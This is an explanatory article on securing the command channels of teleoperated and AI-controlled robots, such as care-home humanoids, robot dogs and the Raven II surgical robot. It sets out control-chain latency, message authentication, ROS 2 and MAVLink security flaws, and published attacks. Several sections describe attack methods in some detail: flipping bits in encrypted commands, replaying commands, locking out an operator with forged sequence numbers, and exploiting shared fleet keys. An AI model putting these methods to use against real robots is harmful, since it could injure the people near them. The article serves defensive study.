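# Command-channel security and accountability for AI-controlled robots

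## How a command reaches a robot

A robot's command channel is every path by which an instruction can reach it and change what it does. On a walking robot, these paths include the radio link to a handheld controller or headset, the owner's phone app, the manufacturer's cloud service, the interface a technician uses to set it up, and any speech or printed text its microphones and cameras pick up. The operator is the person or organisation entitled to direct the robot at a given moment. An intruder is anyone who directs or blocks the robot without being entitled to.

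A wrong command to a robot dog can injure someone within a fraction of a second. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, estimates that a 50 kg robot dog running at 3 m/s has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a 15 kg weight gains by falling 1.5 metres. At a walking pace of 1 m/s, it has 25 joules, which a healthy adult can absorb but a frail adult may not be able to.

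Frail people already live alongside humanoids, though in small numbers. In April 2026 mecwacare had 22 Abi companion robots working full-time in its care homes in Victoria, Australia, among more than 1,500 residents, according to HelloCare's *Australia's largest rollout of humanoid companion robots signals new era* (2026). Nursing researchers in California are studying how care-home residents and staff get on with the same robot (UC Davis Health, *UC Davis launches first long-term U.S. study led by nurses*, 2026). In another research project, care staff remotely controlled a humanoid in private households (Hannover Messe, *Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time*, 2025). Devanthro's account of its own product, *Unveiling our latest Robody*, describes remote operators preparing meals and giving out pills. Users of NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, can book sessions in which a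 trained operator takes temporary control, GeneOnline reports. Fortune (2026) called home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream", and all these projects are still far from a general-purpose robot carer.

Suppose a care home has a humanoid robot that usually works on its own. For awkward jobs, a remote worker puts on a headset and steers the robot's movements directly, which is called teleoperation. In one such job, the worker wants the robot to step towards a resident's chair and hold out a cup.

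### From the operator's hands to the robot

If the worker used a tablet, it would send a short instruction containing a walking speed and a direction, and video would come back to the screen. Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot works this way over Wi-Fi. A headset system sends much more data. *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from consumer parts, in which the operator wears a headset, holds two controllers and straps a tracker to each lower leg. Software estimates the position of 24 points on the operator's body about 80 times a second and streams them over Wi-Fi. The robot's controller uses the points at the wrists and ankles, together with the height and speed of the pelvis, after a calibration that scales the operator's limbs to the robot's.

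Some setups take less input from the operator and leave more of the movement to the robot. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid controller from Nvidia with a mode that tracks only the operator's head and wrists. The operator also sets hand positions, waist height, walking speed and heading, and a planning program works out the leg movements. A worker using this mode decides that the robot should approach the chair, but the program determines where its feet go.

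The instruction then travels to the robot, by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth if the distance is short. When the operator is in another town, it usually passes through a cloud relay, an internet server that forwards commands to the robot. Sabouri describes browser-based control in which commands and video cross the manufacturer's infrastructure. An intruder on the radio link or at the relay holds a man-in-the-middle position and may be able to read, change, delay or drop messages while the operator and robot still appear to be communicating directly. How useful this position is depends on whether the robot can check who sent a command, whether it arrived unaltered and whether it is current.

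### Inside the robot

The instruction arrives at the robot's main computer, which commonly runs the Linux operating system. Separate programs on this computer handle the cameras, planning, balance and logging, and software called middleware carries messages between them. Humanoids often use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of tools and a messaging system that runs on top of Linux. One program publishes messages, such as camera images or a target speed, on a named topic, and any program subscribed to that topic receives them. Without access controls, any program that can publish on the right topic can move the robot.

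Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies of humanoid security and divided the robot into seven layers: the body, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the interface with people. They found that security problems cluster at the boundaries between layers. An intruder with root access can ignore those boundaries and doesn't need access to the radio link. Root is the administrator account on a Linux computer, and whoever controls it can generally read or change any program or file, including the balance software and the logs.

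The next step depends on who is steering the robot. When it works on its own, an AI model turns a goal into movements. This is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language as input. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, explains that one model rarely does the whole job because models that understand images and language are general but slow, while models that drive motors are fast but not general. Figure's later design, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, therefore has three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the request, the middle one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the lowest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

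Many such models plan several steps of movement at a time. The model in *WB-WAM* (2026) predicts 32 steps, and the robot carries out 20 of them, at 20 steps a second, before the model plans again from a new image. If a resident leans forward during that second, the plan doesn't take it into account.

When the remote worker takes over, the worker's movements replace the model's output, and the rest of the chain stays as it was. Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST2*, write the arrangement as two functions:

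$$p_{\text{cmd}} = \pi_{\text{high}}(o, s), \qquad q_{\text{target}} = \pi_{\text{low}}(s, p_{\text{cmd}})$$

Here $o$ is what the cameras show and $s$ is the state of the robot's body. The upper function, $\pi_{\text{high}}$, is either a human operator, helped by software that fits a human pose to the robot's frame, or a trained AI model. Both deliberately produce the same kind of command, $p_{\text{cmd}}$, because the model learns by imitating recordings of the operator. The command contains the body's speed, height, tilt and rate of turn, plus an angle for each joint. The lower function, $\pi_{\text{low}}$, is the balance controller, which turns the command into joint targets 50 times a second. Luo and colleagues call their control loop "source-agnostic". Recorded clips, planned movements and streams from the network all fill one data structure, and the software can switch between them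 without retraining. This is sensible engineering, but a command in the format of Ze and colleagues doesn't identify its sender. Unless another program records where the command came from, the balance controller's input won't show whether a person or a model produced it.

The balance controller does more than pass the request along. As *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out, a humanoid has to stay upright while its legs, waist and arms all move together. Reaching out with a cup shifts the robot's weight, and the controller has to compensate. Its targets go to the motor controllers, which run 500 to 1,000 times a second and in many designs apply a simple rule:

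$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

The first term of the torque $\tau$ pulls a joint from its present angle $q$ towards its target, as a spring would, and the second term damps the motion in proportion to the joint's speed $\dot{q}$. The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the stiffness and the damping. *HWAM* (2026) notes that low-level control, the robot's dynamics and contact with objects can all make the actual movement differ from the requested one.

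### How long the journey takes

The most detailed timing comes from *ExtremControl* (2026), which breaks down the delay between an operator's movement and the robot's on a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use. With a wireless headset, the total delay was 64 milliseconds (ms), and the motors' own lag made up about 70 per cent of it. Other designs have longer delays at other stages. In *From Language to Locomotion* (2025), sending a command from the balance controller to the motor controllers takes 18 to 30 ms.

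| Stage | Typical rate | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Headset reads the operator's body | 60–100 times a second | 8 ms average wait at 60 a second |
| Wi-Fi link | – | 8 ms |
| AI model, when no person is steering | 20–200 movement targets a second | up to a second or more between plans |
| Balance controller, including sending its output | 50 times a second; 1,000 in Figure's design | under 2 ms in *ExtremControl*; 18–30 ms for sending alone in *From Language to Locomotion* |
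| Motors catch up with their targets | 500–1,000 times a second | 46 ms |
| Operator to robot, whole chain | – | 64 ms in *ExtremControl*; 65–245 ms in four systems that Cao and colleagues timed |

Published delays for the same system can differ widely. Ze and colleagues reported a delay of under 100 ms for their system. *ExtremControl* estimated 234 ms for it by timing the movements of operator and robot in published videos, and Cao and colleagues, who ran it themselves, measured 120 ms. Part of the difference comes from which steps the measurement includes. Cao and colleagues measured about 20 ms in their own system using software timestamps, but a median of 65 ms on video (from only 16 pairs of movements), because the timestamps leave out the headset's sensing and the motors' response. An investigator who lines up footage of an accident with a robot's logs will have to allow for such a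 gap. Some controllers also add a delay on purpose. Nvidia's, the slowest of the systems compared, took 245 ms because it holds back 200 ms of the operator's movement in order to look ahead; with a shorter wait it took 145 ms.

These measurements also reflect favourable conditions, because the operator and robot had to be in the same shot to be timed on video. A cloud relay adds a trip across the internet. Human reaction adds roughly 200 ms, so even on the fastest of these systems, a worker who sees the resident lean forward needs more than a quarter of a second to change the robot's movement, not counting the video delay. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels more than 25 centimetres in that time.

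Sabouri considers delays of 50 to 200 ms acceptable for a handheld controller, but warns that a 50 ms delay can make a robot dog miss a step on the stairs and fall. These claims can both be true, depending on where the balance controller runs. In Luo and colleagues' system, it runs on the robot and holds the last position it received if the operator's stream pauses. In *ExtremControl*, it runs on a desktop computer, so an interruption between that computer and the robot would affect the balancing itself. Direct evidence for Sabouri's warning is also limited, since only 15 of the survey's sources tested quadrupeds.

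### A fall in a care home

The robot steps towards the chair with its arm out and knocks the resident to the floor.

The worker may have commanded the movement and misjudged the distance. Depth is hard to judge through a headset, and when Ze and colleagues switched off stereo vision, their operators tended to reach above the object they wanted. The robot's software may also have chosen the movement, either because the worker's session had just ended and the AI model resumed an old task, or because the balance controller made the robot take a quick step to avoid toppling. An intruder may have sent the command over the radio link, through a cloud account or from inside the main computer. Finally, a part may have failed, such as a joint sensor, a camera or a motor. Motors can overheat even in ordinary use, which limited how many towels Ze and colleagues' robot could fold in a row.

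A nurse in the doorway cannot tell whether the worker, the software, the hardware or an intruder is responsible. More than one may be involved. The worker may have ordered the approach while the software placed the foot, or an intruder may have blocked the worker's command to stop without sending any commands. The four are not equally likely. In 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid, which is a reason to look first at the worker, the software and the hardware. But they also catalogued 39 kinds of attack that could work against one, so the lack of known attacks is a weak reason to rule out an intruder.

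The family, the care home and the insurer will want to know whether the channel was secure, who chose the movement, and who is responsible for it. The answers depend on each other. A log entry showing that the worker's account sent the command is evidence against the worker only to the extent that nobody else could have used the account or edited the log. If the channel was open, a careless worker can falsely blame a hacker, and a careful worker can't prove that a hacker really did send the command. Responsibility also depends heavily on who chose the movement. If the worker made a mistake, responsibility likely falls on the worker and the employer. If the software made a bad decision, it likely falls on the maker or on the home that put the robot among frail people. If an intruder sent the command, they may be impossible to find, and attention then moves to whoever left the channel open,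 even though that party didn't choose the movement.

Security also depends on accountability, because whoever expects to pay for a hijacked robot has more reason to secure it and keep good records of its commands. The manufacturer may hold those records on its own servers, even though they could be evidence that it was at fault.

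## What makes a command genuine

The security of a command channel depends on five properties of the commands that cross it. A command to the care-home robot can have any four of them and lack the fifth, as these cases show.

| Property | Definition | A command that lacks only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The robot has checked who sent the command. | A visitor's laptop sends a new "step forward" under the remote worker's name. The worker may give that order, and it arrives promptly and unaltered, but the worker didn't send it. |
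| Integrity | The command arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. | The worker, properly logged in, asks for 0.2 m/s. Somebody on the network changes the figure to 0.8. |
| Freshness | The command is current and not a recording of an earlier one. | An intruder records the worker's "step forward" in the morning and plays it back in the afternoon, while the worker is still on duty. |
| Authorisation | This sender may give this command to this robot now. | The worker's shift ended at two o'clock. The account still works, and at ten past two the worker sends a new command. |
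| Availability | The operator's commands reach the robot in time to be useful. | The worker presses stop, and a jammed Wi-Fi link loses the message. |

Sabouri recounts that researchers have produced such failures on real machines, including the Raven II surgical robot in 2015. Cryptography can establish authentication, integrity and freshness, and it helps to enforce authorisation. It can't provide availability, because it can't recover a jammed message. Strict checks can slightly reduce availability, since a robot that refuses late commands will sometimes refuse a genuine one.

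### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If a command unscrambles into something sensible, that does not prove that a trusted sender wrote it or that it was written recently.

Take the sender first. In public-key encryption, the robot publishes a key that anyone may use to scramble a message to it, so an encrypted command could come from anybody. If the operator and robot share a secret key instead, an outsider can't write an encrypted command from scratch but may still be able to alter one. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message $m$ with one bit of a secret stream $s$:

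$$c = m \oplus s$$

Flipping a bit of the encrypted message $c$ flips the same bit of the decrypted message $m$. An intruder who knows where the speed is in the message can therefore change it without being able to read it, and the robot will decrypt the new speed without any sign of tampering.

Encryption doesn't show that a command is new either. An intruder can record an encrypted command and send it again, and it will decrypt just as well the second time. The intruder doesn't need to be able to read the command, because they can learn what it does by watching how the robot responds to the original.

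Encryption keeps commands secret only if the maker handles the keys well. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the Unitree G1 had two layers of encryption, but fixed keys made it possible to decrypt the robot's configuration files offline. A command that everyone can read may still be genuine if nobody but the claimed sender could have produced or changed it. A care home still has good reason to encrypt its robots' video and commands, because they reveal a lot about its residents.

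### One signed command, step by step

To show that a command is genuine, the sender attaches an authentication tag, a short number that only someone with the secret key can calculate. For example, when the worker's headset sends its 4,817th command of the session, it attaches a tag to that command.

1. **Key.** At the start of the session, the headset and the robot agreed on a secret key, $K$, that no other device has.
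2. **Message.** The headset writes the message, $m$: "robot 7, walk forward at 0.2 m/s". Naming the robot prevents an intruder from redirecting the command to another one.
3. **Sequence number and time.** The headset adds the number $n = 4{,}817$, one higher than the last, and the time of sending, $T$.
4. **Tag.** It calculates the tag from all of these and sends everything except the key:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(n, T, m)$$

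5. **Check.** The robot repeats the calculation with its own copy of $K$ and compares the results. If the tags match, it checks that $n$ is higher than the last number it accepted, that $T$ is recent, and that this worker may give this command now. Only then does it pass the command to the balance controller and store 4,817 as the latest number.

MAC stands for message authentication code. If anyone changes a value in the command from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot calculates a different tag and the command fails the check. An intruder without the key would have to guess the tag, and each guess at a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ chance of being right. The calculation has to include the sequence number and the time, or an intruder could attach new ones to an old command.

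If the robot checked the tag and age of each command but not its sequence number, an intruder could replay recent commands. The headset sends 50 commands a second, or one every 20 ms, so a rule that accepts anything under 100 ms old leaves about 100 ÷ 20 = 5 commands open to replay at any moment. An intruder could send each of them several times before it expires. Repeating "walk at 0.2 m/s" while the robot is already doing so changes little, but if each command moves the hand another centimetre, replaying five of them once pushes the cup 5 cm too far. Replays are most dangerous just after a stop. An old walking command that arrives within the 100 ms can set the robot moving again, and if its controller keeps to the last speed it received, the robot will carry on walking. Checking the sequence number prevents these replays, because a robot that has accepted number 4,817 refuses that number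 and every lower one.

The robot needs an age limit as well as sequence numbers. An intruder could hold back command 4,818 and everything after it, then release them two seconds later. The robot has never seen these commands and their numbers are in order, so only their age shows that they were delayed. To judge age correctly, the robot's clock must agree with the headset's. If it runs 60 ms behind, a command that is 150 ms old appears to be 90 ms old and passes. The robot also has to accept gaps in the numbering, because Wi-Fi loses messages. If the numbering starts again from zero after a restart, the two sides need a new key, or the robot will accept commands recorded in the previous session.

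Engineers often call this procedure signing, although a tag of this kind differs from a digital signature. Both sides hold the same key for a tag, whereas the sender of a digital signature signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The difference matters after an accident, because a robot that can check the worker's tags can also calculate them, so whoever controls the robot could fabricate a tagged command. They couldn't fabricate the worker's digital signature without the private key. Both methods identify a key rather than a person, so if the worker walks away from the headset and a colleague puts it on, the robot won't detect the change.

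### How ROS 2 protects its messages

*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes ROS 2 as the de facto standard for developing robot software. ROS 2 messages usually travel through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard that originated in aerospace, defence and autonomous systems. A newer alternative, Zenoh, has had the highest level of support since 2025, but *Release Lyrical Luth* in the ROS 2 documentation still lists a version of DDS as the default in the 2026 release.

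DDS security starts with certificates, which are signed statements that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. The signer, called a certificate authority, is typically the robot's owner. According to *ROS 2 Security* in the ROS 2 documentation, each program or group of programs needs six files, three for its identity and three for its permissions. The permissions file lists the topics a program may publish to and those it may read. If the camera program may publish only images, an intruder who took it over could send false images but couldn't publish a walking speed.

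When two programs first make contact, they exchange three messages, which Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, set out:

1. The first program sends its certificate details, a public value for agreeing on a key, and a random number.
2. The second replies with its own certificate details, public value and random number, returns the first program's number, and signs the whole message.
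3. The first program signs both random numbers and sends them back.

Each side has to sign a number that the other has only just chosen, so replaying a recording of an old exchange fails. Both programs can work out the same secret from the public values without sending it, and they derive their keys from it. They then protect each message with AES-GCM, which encrypts it and produces an authentication tag in one operation.

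This protection starts when a message enters the DDS software. As *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out, the protection doesn't show that the data match the robot's physical state. False readings from a faulty or manipulated sensor can therefore carry valid tags.

### Why many teams leave it off

ROS 2 ships with all of this switched off. Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart, in *Who Controls Your Robot?*, conclude that neither generation of ROS protects against attackers on the network in its default configuration. Even with security switched on, a program whose security files are missing or wrong still starts by default, but without protection. The owner has to choose a stricter setting to prevent this. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, explains that protected programs refuse to communicate with unprotected ones. A balance controller that started without protection therefore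 could not take commands from the worker's protected headset, but any unprotected program on the network could still reach the controller.

The defaults reflect how people develop robots. Fazzari describes robotics as a field of constant experimentation, in which engineers swap parts in and out. The master switch for security exists partly to make this easier. Every new program needs a certificate and a list of permissions, and a missing permission can look like a fault in the robot. Sabouri reports that teams often give up on security altogether because of the work of configuring these files and managing certificates.

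Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics found more than 643 DDS services open to the public internet in 34 countries, according to Sabouri. Sabouri also describes a 2025 demonstration in which a tampered version of the ROS 2 security software stole keys as it created them, which would let an intruder join even a correctly configured system as a trusted member.

### The flaws that Deng and colleagues found

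A team that does switch security on faces a different set of problems. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, reduced more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code to 23 functions that matter for communication between programs. They modelled these functions in a formal language and used a program called a model checker to search for sequences of events that would break six security requirements. They assumed that an intruder already controlled one robot in a fleet, with its valid certificate, but couldn't break the encryption. They found four flaws:

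- **Old permissions remain valid.** When the owner changes a robot's permissions, the old file still carries a valid signature. A robot that has kept a copy can use it to regain rights that the owner has withdrawn.
- **Running programs keep their rights.** A program loads its permissions when it starts, so one that never restarts never loses any.
- **The default settings sign some message data without encrypting them.** An eavesdropper can therefore learn which programs communicate with which, and infer what each robot is doing.
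- **Permission files reveal too much.** In many official example projects, one robot's file also lists the rights of others, in plain text.

The first two flaws are failures of authorisation. The intruder's commands come from a certified robot, arrive unaltered and are new, but the robot no longer has the right to send them. With the old permissions file, the underlying failure is one of freshness, because ROS 2 checks that the owner signed the file but not that it is the latest one.

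Deng and colleagues tested the flaws in simulated workplaces and on three small wheeled robots. In one simulation, a cleaning robot used expired permissions to shut automatic doors on the others. In the physical tests, the hostile robot sent false positions on behalf of another robot, causing the central planner to steer the victim into walls and other robots. When the researchers switched on the victim's obstacle avoidance, the robot stopped working instead of colliding, because avoiding obstacles conflicted with its orders. This loss of availability is much better than a collision near a frail resident, but it still leaves the robot useless.

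Finding the culprit would have been difficult. Deng and colleagues note that ROS 2 messages didn't identify their publisher and that its security features kept no log. Fazzari explains that ROS 2 doesn't use the logging component defined in the DDS standard because the component is optional and some versions of DDS lack it. A care home could therefore switch on every ROS 2 security feature and still have no record of which program sent the command to step forward.

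The maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. On the researchers' advice, they added instructions for revoking certificates by hand. Since the Humble release of 2022, owners can also give each group of programs a list of certificates to reject, as Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* explains. Revoking the old certificate whenever permissions change can stop a robot from reusing its old file, provided the other robots have received the list. The standard set of six files doesn't include this list, so the owner has to add it. Better settings and more carefully written permission files deal with the two leaks of information.

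Running programs are harder to fix. The owner could make every robot leave the system and rejoin after each change, but this interrupts their work. Deng and colleagues argue that neither authorisation flaw can be fully patched, because an owner can't constantly monitor every robot over an unreliable network. They proposed encrypting each message so that only its permitted recipients can read it, and having each recipient check the sender's signature against a list from the owner. A hostile robot would then gain nothing by keeping its old permissions file, although it could still flood the others with messages. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2025) devised further ways for one party to gain extra privileges or extract information from the others, which suggests that sharing a system with untrusted parties remains risky.

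### One key per robot or one key for all

Signing protects a robot only as well as its maker and owner protect the keys. Sabouri reports that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own encryption keys. When a controller connects, it and the robot check each other's certificates. This prevents an intruder from impersonating the controller with a laptop, or impersonating Spot with a fake robot to collect the operator's commands. The connection then runs over TLS, the protocol that protects web banking, and digitally signed tokens show that a user has logged in. Spot's software is also signed so the robot can detect tampering. Sabouri treats this design as the benchmark for robot dogs, although the description rests mainly on the company's own documents rather than an independent test.

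Building the same key into every robot in a product line is cheaper than giving each robot its own, and Unitree did this for the wireless setup of several models. If a maker has sold 10,000 robots with a shared key, an intruder who buys one and extracts its key can attack all 10,000, rather than just the one they bought. The maker can't revoke the key without updating every robot, and a valid tag no longer shows which device sent a command. An investigator would have to suspect anyone who has extracted the key from one of these robots or read it in something published by a person who had.

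MAVLink, a compact protocol for controlling drones and some ground robots, lies between these designs. Version 1 had no signatures, and version 2 made them optional. A signed MAVLink 2 message has 13 extra bytes: one for the link number, six for a timestamp and six for the tag. The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015, and the sender has to increase it with every message, so it also serves as a sequence number. The tag is the first 48 bits of a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, calculated from a secret key, the message, the link number and the timestamp. The receiver rejects a message if the tag is wrong or the timestamp is no later than the last one from that sender on that link.

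A 48-bit tag is short, but an intruder making 10,000 guesses a second would need about 900 years on average to hit a valid one. The rule for new connections is looser. If the receiver has no earlier timestamp to compare with, for instance after a restart, it accepts messages up to a minute old. At 50 commands a second, as many as 3,000 could be open to replay until a newer message arrives.

MAVLink signing doesn't encrypt messages, and anyone with the secret key can sign as any other holder. If a whole fleet uses one key, a captured drone can pose as the control station. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by security researcher Nick Aleks about a related danger, in which an intruder infects one drone and uses its trusted status to attack the rest. Many systems lack even this protection because their builders left signing off or used a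 version of MAVLink that lacks it. A 2025 security advisory reported that the MAVLink-based control channel of Vision 60, a military robot dog, had no authentication.

All these designs assume that nobody can forge a tag or signature without the key. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that weaknesses their AI models had found in cryptography posed no immediate threat to the public. That gives operators no reason to stop signing commands. But a robot may stay in service for a decade, so its maker should be able to replace its cryptographic algorithms as well as its keys.

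### The delay that protection adds

Every tag takes time to calculate and check, and teams sometimes give this as a reason to leave security off. Published measurements of the added delay differ. In wired tests of an early version of ROS 2, Kim and colleagues found that DDS security almost doubled the delay for some message sizes, while a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two machines, added less. The 2025 thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* reports the opposite ranking. Averaged over a million messages, the delay was 1.55 times the unprotected delay with DDS security, 3.06 times with a VPN and 4.19 times with both. The two tests used different software and equipment, and Kim and colleagues ran theirs inside virtual machines, so neither shows which method is faster on a given robot.

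Multiples like these can also sound worse than they are, because the unprotected delay is often tiny. In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent messages over Wi-Fi between two desktop computers in a mock-up of a hospital monitoring system. DDS security raised the average delay from about 1.9 to 2.1 ms for 32-byte messages, and from about 3.5 to 4.0 ms for 8,192-byte messages. Ordinary variation in the Wi-Fi link affected the delay more than the cryptography did.

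If protecting a short message such as a walking command adds a similar delay on a robot, the operator will never notice it. An extra 0.2 ms is about 0.3 per cent of the 64 ms that *ExtremControl* measured between an operator's movement and the robot's. At 50 commands a second, it is 1 per cent of the 20 ms between commands. Delay is therefore a poor reason to leave the link to the operator unprotected.

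The argument is stronger inside the robot. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1 ms per cycle, and 0.2 ms would take a fifth of it. The true figure will differ because these messages travel over short cables, often between processors slower than a desktop computer's. Sabouri adds that guaranteed delivery, in which the sender repeats lost messages, further increases the overhead of DDS security, which matters most for topics that carry 100 to 1,000 messages a second.

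A designer can sign everything that enters the robot and leave the fastest motor loop unsigned, on wiring that the network can't reach. An intruder with root access to the main computer could then command the motors directly, without a valid signature. Signing the motor commands as well would do little to prevent this if the main computer stores the key, because root access generally includes access to the key. A separate security chip could keep the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the main computer might still be able to use the chip to sign false commands.

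## Attacks on the link between operator and robot

An attacker on the link between operator and robot can read, drop, delay, alter or forge messages without compromising the computer at either end. The robot may then carry out commands the operator didn't send, or carry out the operator's commands too late to be useful.

The remote worker in the care home could face several kinds of attack. An intruder may alter the worker's commands, for example by turning a slow step into a fast one. They may take over, so that the robot follows the intruder's commands instead of the worker's. They may block the worker's commands (denial of service). Or they may leave the commands alone and falsify the images sent back to the worker. If the headset shows a recording of an empty chair, the worker may steer the robot into a resident who has since sat down, even though every command is genuine.

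These attacks overlap. An intruder who drops messages at random makes the robot hard to use, but one who drops only the stop commands in effect alters the worker's instructions. Campazas-Vega, Álvarez-Aparicio and colleagues (2025), in *Procedimiento de auditoría de ciberseguridad para sistemas autónomos*, audited four commercial robots at the University of León in Spain. On one of them, an industrial arm, they caused a denial of service even though every message arrived, by altering the commands sent to the gripper so that it wouldn't close when programmed to.

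### The Raven II experiments

*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015), the founding study of such attacks, describes experiments at the University of Washington that attacked the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot built for research. Its designers had in mind remote surgery in places such as battlefields and disaster areas, where the only network might be public or improvised. In an earlier field test in the Mojave Desert, operators had controlled the robot over the internet, with a drone relaying the last stretch of the link.

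The team connected its own computer to the network between the surgeon's console and the robot. Twenty engineering and computing students, aged 19 to 28, then used the robot's arms to move three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other, a shortened version of a standard training exercise for surgeons. Earlier research had found that, with practice, surgeons and other people do about equally well at such simple tasks, so students were reasonable stand-ins for surgeons in this exercise, though not in an operation.

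**Lost commands.** The console sends about 1,000 commands a second. When the attacking computer dropped 55 per cent of them at random, the students could still operate the robot but had trouble grasping the blocks. At 90 per cent, the robot was almost unusable. Dropping commands in runs of 100, or a tenth of a second at a time, was more disruptive, and the arms moved jerkily even when the computer dropped only a fifth of the runs.

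The command format helps explain why grasping suffered. Each command to the Raven II gives a change in position rather than a target position. If a surgeon's hand moves 10 mm over 100 commands and 55 of them are lost, the arm stops about 5.5 mm short, and the next command does not make up the difference. A robot that receives target positions would catch up as soon as one command got through.

**Delayed commands.** The team also delayed the commands and the robot's feedback by an amount that varied with each message. Three students took 33 to 65 seconds to complete the task without the delay and 72 to 745 seconds with it. Bonaci and colleagues report an average fivefold increase, but the times they list average 46 seconds without the delay and 310 with it, which is closer to sevenfold.

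They also suggest that a delay varying between 100 and 250 milliseconds (ms) was the worst. Most of the ten students who rated the difficulty agreed, but the differences between the delays weren't statistically significant. The completion times are also inconclusive, since one student finished in 87 seconds under that delay and took 745 under another. The experiment shows convincingly that an unsteady delay makes a robot much harder to use, but it provides little evidence about which kind is worst. It may not have measured delay alone. If each message received its own random delay, many probably arrived out of order, and the Raven II discards out-of-order commands.

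The attacking computer next changed the commands themselves, reversing movements, scaling them up or down at random, and opening the gripper when the student had closed it. Most of these changes were obvious at once, but false positions within the arm's normal range were the hardest to notice. A single altered message about the gripper greatly affected the task.

Five students rated this part of the experiment. All finished, and they adapted to the changes within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the arms' movements were completely inverted. Their average rating for the difficulty of the whole task rose only from 4.4 to 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. But when the team combined several alterations at random, the students dropped blocks, moved the arms out of bounds or triggered the emergency stop.

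The students' success in adapting offers little reassurance, because they knew that attacks were coming and could safely pause while moving blocks on a pegboard. A humanoid walking at 1 m/s covers 1 to 1.5 metres while its operator works out what is wrong.

### Takeover and the emergency stop

None of the attacks so far shut the student out. To take over completely, the intruder only had to listen to the traffic and add false commands to it, without standing between the console and the robot.

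The Raven II accepted commands from any sender and used sequence numbers only to put them in order. If an intruder sent a false command with a higher number than the surgeon's, the robot treated it as the newest command and treated the commands in between as lost. From then on it rejected the surgeon's real commands as out of date. The intruder could lock the surgeon out this way because no authentication tag covered the sequence numbers.

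The Raven II halts if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area, which protects the patient when a surgeon slips or a part fails. In their most efficient attack, Bonaci and colleagues stopped the robot with a single false command for such a movement. By repeating the command, they could prevent anyone from restarting the robot, which would make an operation impossible.

A robot can check who sent a command before checking whether it is dangerous, so that a forged command never reaches the software that decides to stop. This is better than removing the emergency stop, which protects against faults, and faults are far more common than attacks. However, an intruder who can block the link can still halt any robot that stops when it loses contact with its operator.

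### What encryption did and did not cure

Bonaci and colleagues recommended encrypting and authenticating the traffic, and tested encryption on a desktop computer placed between the console and the robot. Memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes, and processor load didn't noticeably change with 128-, 192- or 256-bit keys. They gave no figure for the added delay, but later measurements by Gambo and colleagues suggest it would be negligible. Distributing the keys is also easier than on most networks, because both ends usually have staff who can agree on a secret by telephone.

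Authentication would have blocked the altered commands, the takeover and the single-message stop, but it can't prevent an intruder from dropping or delaying genuine messages, or from flooding the network with useless ones. According to the University of Washington's account of the work, flooding made the robot jerky and harder to use, and encryption isn't effective against it.

Bonaci and colleagues therefore proposed defences that don't rely on cryptography. The robot could raise an alarm if it receives two streams of commands at once, or if unusually many arrive out of order. It could also limit how many commands it carries out per second, so that an intruder can't hold back a batch and release it as one violent movement. An ordinary checksum, a short number calculated from the message, catches accidental errors, but an intruder who changes a message can calculate a new checksum without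 a key. The checksum they also propose is therefore a weaker defence than they suggest when they say it would have prevented the alteration of commands.

Bonaci and colleagues also doubted that the video should be protected, because they expected this to slow the traffic too much. That objection is now much weaker, since Gambo and colleagues found that protection added only a small delay, even for larger messages. Leaving video unprotected is also dangerous. Bonaci and colleagues described attacks with false feedback but tested only the delays. Campazas-Vega and colleagues tested a false-feedback attack on a small robot dog, the Unitree A1, and replaced its camera images with forgeries in real time.

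The Washington team was also working on "operator signatures", which identify surgeons by the forces they apply to the controls. Unlike a key, such a signature could help detect a stranger at the right console. It couldn't detect false video, because the real surgeon would still be operating the controls.

In 2015, these attacks posed little immediate threat to patients. According to the University of Washington, surgical robots in clinical use used different channels, typically a hardwired connection to a surgeon in the same room. The Raven II was not approved for clinical use.

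### Checking a command against physics

A hardwired link between operator and robot offers no protection against malicious software already on the robot's control computer. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied this case, also on a Raven II, assuming that an intruder had got into the hospital's network and installed the software. The attack exploits a weakness similar to that of the operator's link, but one step further along, in the connection between the control software and the motors.

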